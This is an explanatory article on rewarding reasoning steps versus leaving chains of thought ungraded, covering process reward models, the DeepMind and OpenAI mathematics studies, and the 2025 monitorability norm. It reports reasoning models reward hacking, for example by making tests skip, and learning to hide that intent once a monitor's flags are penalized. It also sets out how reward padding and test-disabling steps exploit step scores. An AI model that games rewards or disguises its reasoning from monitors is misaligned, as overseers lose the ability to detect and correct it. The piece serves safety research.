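# Rewarding reasoning steps versus leaving a model's reasoning ungraded

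## Step-level rewards, and why developers now avoid grading reasoning

A chain of thought, also called a model's reasoning, is the text a language model writes while working on a task, before it answers or acts. It began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers reported that models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, specifically to reason this way, and other developers followed with similar models, now called reasoning models.

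Developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries many responses to a task, a scoring rule gives each response a number, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The score can depend on the final answer alone or on the reasoning as well. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at several AI companies recommended scoring each step of the reasoning as the safer choice. Since 2025, several developers and many safety researchers have recommended nearly the opposite, leaving the reasoning ungraded, because a model rewarded or penalized for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that misleads readers. Both groups want people to be able to follow how a model arrives at what it does.

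### What training does to reasoning that nobody grades

Suppose a model receives a problem x, writes reasoning z and then gives an answer y. In the simplest set-up a program compares y with the known solution and returns a reward R(y) of 1 or 0. This is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the result. Training still changes the reasoning. In the basic form of the usual method, policy gradient, each attempt moves the model's parameters in proportion to

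R(y) × ∇[log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The reasoning z appears inside the brackets although the reward ignores it. A correct answer therefore makes everything that came before it more likely, useful steps and idle ones alike. Over many attempts the idle parts roughly average out, and the habits of reasoning that tend to end in correct answers accumulate. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the researchers describe this as a search for whichever chains of thought are most useful for reaching a well-rewarded answer.

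*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares ungraded reasoning to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. Training shapes both only through their contribution to the result, so the reasoning can contain things that developers train the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to misbehave. The paper contrasts this with an ordinary chat model asked to think aloud. That model's steps are part of its visible output, so training selects them for looking helpful and harmless, like everything else it writes.

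The developer can add a second score, S(z), which a reader or program computes from the reasoning itself. The total reward is then R(y) + λS(z), where λ sets the weight of the second score. Training makes wording that raises S more likely, whether or not it helps with the answer. Such a push is called optimisation pressure. S might measure whether each step is valid, but it might equally measure brevity, style or the absence of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues call all four process supervision, which means feedback on the individual steps by which a model reaches a result. Much of the later argument depends on whether the four belong together.

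### One solution, scored two ways

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 3. The two flawed solutions below have the labels a careful marker would give them.

| | Solution A | Label | Solution B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 | correct | 4 × 12 = 48 | correct |
| Step 2 | 48 − 30 = 12 | wrong | 48 − 30 = 18 | correct |
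| Step 3 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 | wrong | 18 ÷ 6 = 4 | wrong |
| Final answer | 3 | correct | 4 | wrong |

Solution A makes a subtraction error, then divides by the number of trays instead of the size of a bag, and the two mistakes cancel out. A simple outcome reward gives A full marks and B none, even though B's reasoning is better.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a second model that developers train to predict, from a whole solution, whether its final answer is right. For the solutions above, its training targets are 1 for A and 0 for B. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on the step labels instead, so its targets are 1, 0, 0 for A and 1, 1, 0 for B. Unlike a single score for the whole solution, its feedback shows where the first error is. To rank whole solutions, a developer can treat each step's score as the probability that the step is correct and multiply the scores. If a PRM gave A's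 steps 0.99, 0.03 and 0.05, A would score about 0.0015. A sound solution with steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would score about 0.94.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers, but it reads the reasoning to make its prediction, so a developer who uses its score as a reward puts some pressure on how the reasoning looks. A program that checks only whether the last line equals 3 avoids that direct pressure. When people now talk about leaving reasoning ungraded, they mean using something like that program.

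### The earlier case for supervising process

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in language models and noted that reasoning errors are hard to detect and matter in their own right in fields such as education. The safety argument extended beyond arithmetic. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) gave its fullest early statement in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written at Ought, a research organisation working on AI for tasks such as literature review.

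They started from the observation that people often trust a result without having seen similar results succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for trials, discard those with a high risk of bias and combine the rest. They can then defend the conclusion by defending each step. A designer can build an AI system in this way by breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense independently and training each piece on its own human demonstrations or feedback.

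Stuhlmüller and Byun saw two advantages in process supervision. A system trained this way could work on questions where outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as a policy's effects over decades. It would also have nothing to game. Developers cannot specify a goal like "cause no side effects that people would object to if they understood them", so they train on proxies, measurements that go up when things seem good. A capable enough system will raise the measurement in whatever way is easiest, and corrupting a sensor or an institution may be easier than doing the job. They called process supervision "safety by construction" because people would understand the role of every component before they saw what the whole system did.

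Anthropic made a similar case in its 2023 public statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company expected human experts to keep understanding the steps AI systems take, because a step would be encouraged only if it could be justified to a human. A system would get no reward for succeeding by inscrutable or harmful means, and it would get negative feedback for acquiring resources or deceiving people along the way. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level, but it also wanted to find the approach's limits and learn what happens when developers mix the two kinds of training.

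At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues went further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), calling process supervision "inherently safer" and citing Stuhlmüller and Byun. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described the benefit as training a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans". Safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known in the field as an alignment tax. The researchers found that the tax was negative for process supervision, at least in mathematics, because it picked out correct answers better than outcome supervision did.

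Ought's argument concerned a different kind of system from OpenAI's. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagined many small components with as little hidden computation between them as possible. They warned against judging a system by its labelled parts, using the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with a network that looks like a model of the world. Because MuZero's developers optimised all of its networks together for reward, that network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the game. A step-scored language model is one large network with a readable output. Scoring the steps checks the text, and it checks the computation only as far as the text reflects it. Text that reflects the computation is called faithful, and OpenAI's 2023 argument mostly took faithfulness for granted.

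### The recommendation to leave reasoning alone

By early 2025, OpenAI was training reasoning models whose chains of thought contained explicit plans to cheat. The cheating was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. A second model, called a monitor, could catch much of this by reading the reasoning. The researchers then lowered the reward when the monitor flagged cheating. The model cheated less often, but it still cheated, and its reasoning no longer revealed it.

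OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (10 March 2025) advised against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models", where CoT means chain of thought. This advice is narrower than the slogans that grew out of it, since it covers only strong, direct pressure and holds only until researchers understand such pressure better. OpenAI's researchers reported that light pressure had produced models that were both more capable and better behaved. They still urged "extreme caution" with it because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. For companies that want to show users a presentable version of the reasoning, they proposed having a separate model summarise or clean it up, leaving the original unrestricted.

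The problem is hard to avoid because no term in the reward favours cheating less over cheating undetected. Let h be the share of attempts in which the model cheats, q the chance that the monitor flags a cheating attempt, and c the penalty for a flag. The expected penalty is h × q × c. Training can reduce it by lowering h, which is what the developer wants, or by lowering q, which ruins the monitor. If a successful cheat brings extra reward g, each cheating attempt has a net value of g − qc, which rises towards g as q falls towards zero.

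This argument predates the experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that people inside the company had speculated since at least 2023 that training bad thoughts out of a model's reasoning would lead the model to disguise them. Zvi Mowshowitz collected both remarks in *The Most Forbidden Technique* soon after OpenAI published, and the norm's popular name comes from his title.

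Mowshowitz states the rule much more strictly than OpenAI did. He writes that developers should train on the final output and never on the method that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that method, because those techniques are how a developer learns that something has gone wrong. His version covers every tool for looking inside a model, including reading its written reasoning. He also counts indirect pressure, as when a developer reads the reasoning, finds a loophole and patches the training environment, thereby using information from monitoring to decide what the model is trained on next. OpenAI's researchers had already raised this possibility and found no evidence of such an effect so far. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule would forbid one of the main practical uses of reading the reasoning, and he concedes that following it is "really, really hard".

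Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably not optimise against the reasoning, but worried that people were treating this as a solution. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even if training had never penalised deceptive reasoning. The algebra doesn't cover that case because it describes only what a model learns from a penalty.

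In July 2025 the position gained broad institutional backing from Korbak and forty colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning remains, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. They left room for process supervision where the gain in safety is worth the loss of readability. They declined to say whether companies should show reasoning to the public, because doing so creates pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

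In a talk on the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss these considerations. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adopted a soft version of the norm. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises, "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", but adds that process supervision might turn out to be the right choice even if it somewhat weakens monitoring.

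### Monitorability, and two reasons to expect it

All these documents are meant to protect monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing or will do. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. As Mowshowitz summarises the paper behind OpenAI's recommendation, reasoning is faithful with respect to a behaviour if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that behaviour. Few chains of thought would meet that standard, but a monitor needs much less. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test and then deletes it, the monitor has enough information, even if the chain of thought omits half of the computation behind the decision. A chain of thought can also contain the information in a form the monitor cannot decipher, which the paper treats separately as a problem of legibility.

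Researchers have started to measure monitorability directly. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose several kinds of test. In one, the experimenter makes a controlled change to the model's situation and looks at what a monitor can detect from the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to be informative. The model may need to reason in writing to do the task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. How useful a monitor is depends on which reason applies.

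Models need to write out their reasoning on tasks that take enough steps in sequence because of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer processes each token, a word or piece of a word, through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but a result from the top can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. Without this writing, the depth of the stack limits how many dependent steps the model can chain together, however much text it is given. Each new token allows another pass through the stack, so the chain of thought serves as working memory on these tasks. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this memory, because the models learned from human text and by default use words roughly as people do.

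A model that needs written reasoning as working memory cannot easily carry out a long, intricate plan without leaving a trace of it. This is reassuring if the gravest harms require such plans. The authors think many do, but consider the question open. Even so, the model might not write down the revealing part. It could use its working memory for the harmless portion of a task and work out the harmful portion within a single pass.

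Models also tend to write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to. Many of the cheats OpenAI caught were simple. In one, the model explained that it would make the testing software skip every test, then added a few lines of code to do so. A capable coding model probably doesn't need to spell out such a trick before performing it. If so, the monitor was relying on a habit, and habits are what training changes most easily. Korbak and colleagues list some things that might override this habit, including a penalty on the length of the reasoning or the model's knowledge that someone is reading it. They say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much depends on habit.

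The distinction also suggests where grading reasoning does the most damage. If a model can misbehave without writing out its intentions, penalizing stated bad intentions can remove the statements without changing the behaviour. A model that needs the written steps would have to give up the plan or disguise the steps so that they still work as memory, which is harder. I would therefore expect obfuscation, meaning reasoning that looks harmless while the misbehaviour continues, to appear first in misbehaviour simple enough not to need written steps.

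### Was there ever a consensus for process supervision?

The change of advice looks abrupt, and people who lived through it disagree about what the earlier advice was. In the discussion that followed the July 2025 paper, one reader said that a couple of years earlier the safety community had agreed to favour process-based RL over outcome-based RL, and quoted the mathematics papers and Anthropic's statement as proof. The reader thought this view had faded because outcome-based training worked better and had not so far produced the opaque reasoning its critics feared. The reader worried that if developers dropped "don't optimise for outcomes" as soon as it put them at a disadvantage, they might drop "don't optimise against the chain of thought" just as fast.

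Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that he remembered no such agreement. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had explicitly wanted to avoid process-based RL for safety reasons, to keep pressure off the chain of thought, and that he had argued with Kokotajlo about it. He could think of perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who favoured process-based RL on safety grounds. He did not know the situation at Anthropic but would have been surprised to find the idea central there. Another participant agreed, recalling that some safety researchers had tried to hold that position but most had not, and that it never had as much support as monitorability now does.

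Nobody has surveyed the field, so the evidence is limited to published papers and people's memories, which conflict less than the exchange suggests. The papers show that researchers at three leading companies endorsed process supervision, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. Kokotajlo's own account of what people were saying inside OpenAI in 2023 supports Shah's view of that company. Some people have also been on both sides of the supposed divide. Bowen Baker worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step* and later on OpenAI's 2025 experiment. He is also a senior author of the July 2025 paper, which two of his 2023 co-authors, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed.

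The term "process-based supervision" is itself part of the trouble. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* traces it from Paul Christiano and Ought to the writer Holden Karnofsky, and its author reports needing a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to find out what he meant by it. In that usage, a human approves each action in advance, and training gives the action no credit for its later consequences. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a recent method of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which can be applied to a model's actions without grading its private reasoning. Shah still favours process-based RL in this sense, and said he would never have objected to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers. His concern is with long tasks where success is hard to define. The experiments that made process supervision well known used school and competition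 mathematics, where tasks are short and answers can be checked.

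## Two studies that compared step labels with answer labels in mathematics

Two papers supplied most of the early experimental evidence for process supervision, one from DeepMind in 2022 and one from OpenAI in 2023. Both used mathematics problems that current models solve easily. People still cite them as evidence about what happens when developers optimise reasoning, although only the DeepMind team trained a model on scores of its own reasoning.

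### Grade-school problems at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

The DeepMind researchers trained a language model with 70 billion parameters in several ways. In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the most outcome-based method, the researchers showed the same model five worked examples in its prompt and then trained it using only final answers.

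The researchers used expert iteration for RL. In each round, the model generated solutions to the training problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones that a filter selected. They tried three filters, two of which were applied to 96 complete solutions per problem. The first kept every solution with the right final answer, and the second kept only the solution that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest. The third was applied at each step of a solution. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, a process reward model (PRM) selected one, and the model continued from there. The researchers trained the PRM on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and everything from the mistake onwards counted as incorrect.

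Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. The researchers left wrong answers out of the second measure because a program can easily discard those, and they wanted to measure the mistakes it would miss. In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and correctly answered 12.

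At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote over final answers or a reward model chose among them. Two raters then checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model. In the table, the low end of each range counts an error only if both raters saw one, and the high end counts an error if either rater did.

| Training | Chosen by | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
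|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Imitation | majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | majority vote | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 20.2 |
| Prompt, then RL on final answers | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | ORM | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 14.2 |
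| Prompt, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Imitation, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

### Did RL on final answers make the reasoning worse?

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, but the model that learned only from final answers has a much higher trace error. Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

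The experiment can't show whether RL caused the gap, because nobody measured the prompted model's trace error before its RL began. Its reasoning may have been just as bad at the start. The only before-and-after comparison starts from the imitation-trained model. After RL on final answers, that model's trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1% under majority voting and fell from 4.4% to 3.7% when an ORM chose the solutions. Each change amounts to one or two solutions out of 200. The paper reports the rise as statistically insignificant, yet still cites it as support for the view that outcome training produces right answers for wrong reasons.

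The raters were also less reliable on this task than on the PRM's training data. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution with a right answer was sound, compared with 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training data. Most of the solutions with right answers were sound, so two raters who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34.

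Later findings are also mixed. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, a 2025 paper that also used GSM8K, reports that RL on final answers made the steps more coherent, especially on problems the model newly learned to solve, but cautions that coherent steps may still be wrong. For *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the written reasoning influenced the model's answer less after training than before. They also found that a little supervised training on good reasoning before RL helped considerably. That fits the DeepMind table, where models that began with human solutions had lower trace error after RL on final answers than models that began with a prompt.

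### An answer-trained scorer that checked steps

In the DeepMind study, the ORM's predictions unexpectedly agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer-based labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to compute the final answer itself and check the solution against it. When they replaced the final-answer filter with the ORM during RL, the prompted model's trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though its training used no human step labels.

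They warned that this result might not hold outside mathematics. In mathematics, bad steps rarely lead to good answers, so a scorer trained on answers can improve its predictions by recognising good steps. But if an assistant earns high ratings by manipulating its users, an ORM trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation.

The study therefore supports only a fairly narrow conclusion about optimising reasoning. When both methods started from a prompted model, RL on a reward model's scores, which depended on the written steps, produced steps that human raters judged correct more often than those produced by RL on final answers alone. The raters came from the same pool as the people who labelled the PRM's training data, so learning to write steps that merely looked right to them could have improved both the PRM's scores and the trace-error results. The arithmetic problems also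 involved no plan that a model might conceal. The researchers noted that the dataset ruled out studying certain safety problems, and that written reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

### PRM800K and competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and collected far more labels. Their generator, the model that wrote the solutions, was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. Human labellers marked each step of its solutions positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of reaching the answer.

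In a short first phase, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each step, which proved repetitive. For the remaining 95% of the data, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative. The researchers selected solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in all. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, though 73% of the steps are correct.

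To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the PRM's step scores, counting neutral steps as correct. Multiplying slightly penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.82, and twenty such steps to 0.67, even if every step is sound. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both solutions 0.98. The choice hardly mattered in practice, with 78.2% of the test problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

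The researchers compared the scorers using best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the scorer ranks them, and a program checks the final answer of the top one. With N = 1,860, the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and a majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM's lead widened as N grew. On recent school and competition exams in science and mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8%, and the vote 61.3%.

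The ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and, unlike the PRM's, consisted of randomly sampled solutions. To compare the labels on the same data, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM, instead of human labellers, marked identical sets of solutions in different ways. Step labels gave better results than whole-solution labels at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large PRM than from a check of the final answer, since the PRM could reject solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

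DeepMind had found almost no difference between its reward models in final-answer error, 14.8% with the ORM against 14.1% with the PRM. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale. In their account, a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels, and many step labels do better. They also argue that step labels help most on hard problems. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so the scorer learns little from knowing that the final answer was wrong.

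### Why the safety claim went untested

The OpenAI paper called process supervision "inherently safer", but its experiment did not reward the generator's reasoning. In the section on scope, the researchers wrote, "We do not attempt to improve the generator with reinforcement learning (RL)." They fine-tuned the generator once on its own correctly answered solutions, to teach it to put each step on a new line, and then left it fixed. They used the 800,000 step labels to train the PRM, which does not write solutions.

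The paper describes RL on the generator as a natural next step that was intentionally left out. The company's announcement is less clear. It opens by saying that OpenAI had "trained a model" to solve mathematical problems "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which most readers would take to mean that the model solving the problems received the rewards.

A test of the safety claim would need a generator trained on step scores and a measure of whether its reasoning had become more trustworthy or merely better at satisfying the PRM. The study had neither. It didn't report trace error even for the solutions the PRM selected, because a program graded them only by their final answers. The claim of a "negative alignment tax" has the same limitation. Step labels made a better tool for picking right answers, but the study didn't measure the drawbacks or benefits of training a model to reason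 in approved steps.

The paper prints four flawed solutions that the PRM accepted, including one with a subtle counting error and another that gives a sequence's period as 12 terms instead of 10. These mistakes are a reason to expect trouble with RL, because it would reward the generator for repeating them, whereas a mistake made when the PRM is only selecting solutions affects one answer.

### How much pressure selection applies

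Best-of-N selection still applies optimisation pressure, because it favours solutions that score well. The strength of this pressure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the solutions the generator writes and those that are selected. This divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes a solution, averaged over the selected solutions and expressed in nats.

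To work this out, give each solution a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's solutions that score below it. Without ties, u is spread evenly for a single random solution. The best of N falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its rank is N·u^(N−1) where it used to be 1. The divergence is therefore

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N−1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N−1)/N

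because the average of ln u under the new density is −1/N. For N = 1,860 this gives 7.53 − 1.00, or about 6.5 nats. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, best-of-N does roughly what taking the top 1/N of the distribution would do, and that would cost ln N.

The formula goes back at least to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and many later papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large N becomes, selection can at most make the good one certain, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound is close to exact when the generator almost never produces the same text twice, as one would expect with long solutions.

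Selecting from more solutions can also make results worse. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They suggested that larger searches turned up solutions that fooled the scorer. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar slight decline with their ORM on the easiest fifth of problems, but not with their PRM. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model as a stand-in for the truth and found that the score it gave rose and then fell as selection grew stronger.

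But selection can only pick from the solutions the generator already writes, and choosing one of N attempts makes any given kind of solution at most N times as common. One problem in the OpenAI paper has a pass rate of 0.1%, so a batch of 1,860 attempts should contain about two correct ones, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. Selection did not change the generator's weights, so its chance of solving the problem on the next attempt was still 0.1%.

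For the same reason, selection cannot teach a model to hide anything. A model learns to hide a plan by becoming more likely to carry it out without writing it down, and that requires a change in its weights. A scorer that gives low scores to stated plans to cheat, such as a monitor used to reject samples, may discard solutions that contain such plans and keep one that cheats without stating a plan. The user then sees a misleading solution, but the generator does not become more likely to write another.

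Each RL update builds on the model that the last one produced. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its RL runs typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to decline. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by their divergence, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal, and some of RL's divergence comes from changes that don't improve the score. So 6.5 nats of selection isn't necessarily equivalent to two-thirds of such a run.

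Expert iteration turns selection into training by fine-tuning the model on the selected samples. In the PRM version of DeepMind's experiment, choosing the best of 96 candidates shifted the distribution by up to 3.6 nats at each step, or as much as 14 nats over a four-step solution, and fine-tuning then trained part of that shift into the weights. This was the only training run in either study that used a PRM's scores to update a model's weights. Compared with using the PRM only to select solutions from the imitation-trained model, it lowered final-answer error from 14.1% to 12.9%, while trace error changed little, from 3.5% to 3.8%.

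## Training on step scores by reinforcement learning, and how models exploit them

From late 2023, researchers rewarded models for their own reasoning steps during RL, an experiment that OpenAI had left out. Most of them worked on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Several groups found that the step scores kept rising while the model got worse at mathematics.

### From a step score to a change in the model

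In each round of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, and a program splits them into steps. The program may cut at blank lines or at labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2" that the prompt tells the model to write. The PRM then scores each step, reading only the problem and the solution up to that point.

The algorithm must next decide how much credit each step deserves. The usual rule in RL adds up all the rewards from that step to the end:

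G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the score of step t, and γ, a number at or just below 1, discounts later rewards. The rule suits games, where a good move may lead to a reward much later. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average over other attempts at the same problem, from G_t. Training makes the words of that step more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most runs also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point, and many add a reward for a right final answer. The total reward then has the form R(y) + λS(z), where S(z) is the sum of the step scores.

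### What happens when a model pads its solution

Suppose a PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, so the third is probably wrong. The model then adds five harmless steps, perhaps restating the question, and each scores 0.95.

| Way of combining the scores | Three steps | With five padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 6.65 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.144 | 0.11 |

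The sum more than triples, although the solution is as wrong as before. If γ is 1, credit for the wrong step rises from 0.2 to 4.95 because it includes the scores of the padding steps that follow. Dividing the sum by the number of steps doesn't help, since the average rises too. The minimum stays the same, and the product falls slightly with each padding step.

A product can also serve as a step-by-step reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the reward for each step to the logarithm of the PRM's probability. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, and none of them is above zero, so a padding step at 0.95 lowers the total reward by about 0.05 instead of raising it by 0.95.

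Best-of-N selection normally uses the minimum or the product of the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did. The same PRM can therefore work well for choosing among finished solutions but fail when an RL algorithm adds its scores together.

### Automatic labels and the chance of success

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses sampling instead. A second model, called the completer, continues the solution several times from the step being labelled, and a program checks the final answers. Under the "hard" rule, the step counts as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. Under the "soft" rule, its label is the share of continuations that do. The researchers labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step. They also labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with these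 manual labels 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and less often with more.

RL on the resulting PRM's scores raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. RL on an ORM's scores raised the same model to 81.8% and 31.3%. This was encouraging for step rewards, but the experiment compared only two learned scorers. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could have rewarded the model with a simple answer check, which is harder to fool.

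*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A step can have that potential without being valid, and the reverse also happens. If the completer has probability p of reaching the right answer from a given step, N continuations give the step a hard label of "good" with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the completer recovers from a subtraction error one time in five, the wrong step has a 59% chance of passing as good with four continuations and an 83% chance with eight. This would explain why more continuations made the hard labels less accurate. If a problem is so hard that the completer finishes it correctly only one time in twenty from a sound step, that step has a 66% chance of being labeled bad with eight continuations. *SCAN* (2025) describes such labels as estimates of the completer's potential, which can differ considerably from the correctness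 of the step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses two tests to compare process reward models (PRMs) trained on labels from several sources. In ProcessBench, a PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

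| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human markers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, and they used the least data. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the human-labelled PRM scored 44.3, while the better of the continuation-labelled ones scored 19.8. The Qwen continuation labels were slightly better for picking right answers, as expected of labels that predict success, but a plain majority vote beat all four PRMs, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues improved their data by keeping only the solutions where the judge and the continuations located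 the error in the same place, about 40% of the total. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also uses a judge, instructed to mark a step incorrect if the later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer was right.

Continuation labels don't fit the original safety argument, in which a step earned reward only if a person could see why it was justified, because they reward any step that makes success likely. Suppose the task is to fix a program and success means that the tests pass. A step that disables the tests would get a top label, since nearly every continuation from it would "succeed". RL on such scores spreads an outcome reward across the steps and keeps any incentive to cheat that the outcome reward created.

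### Filler steps, unfinished plans and "Happy Birthday"

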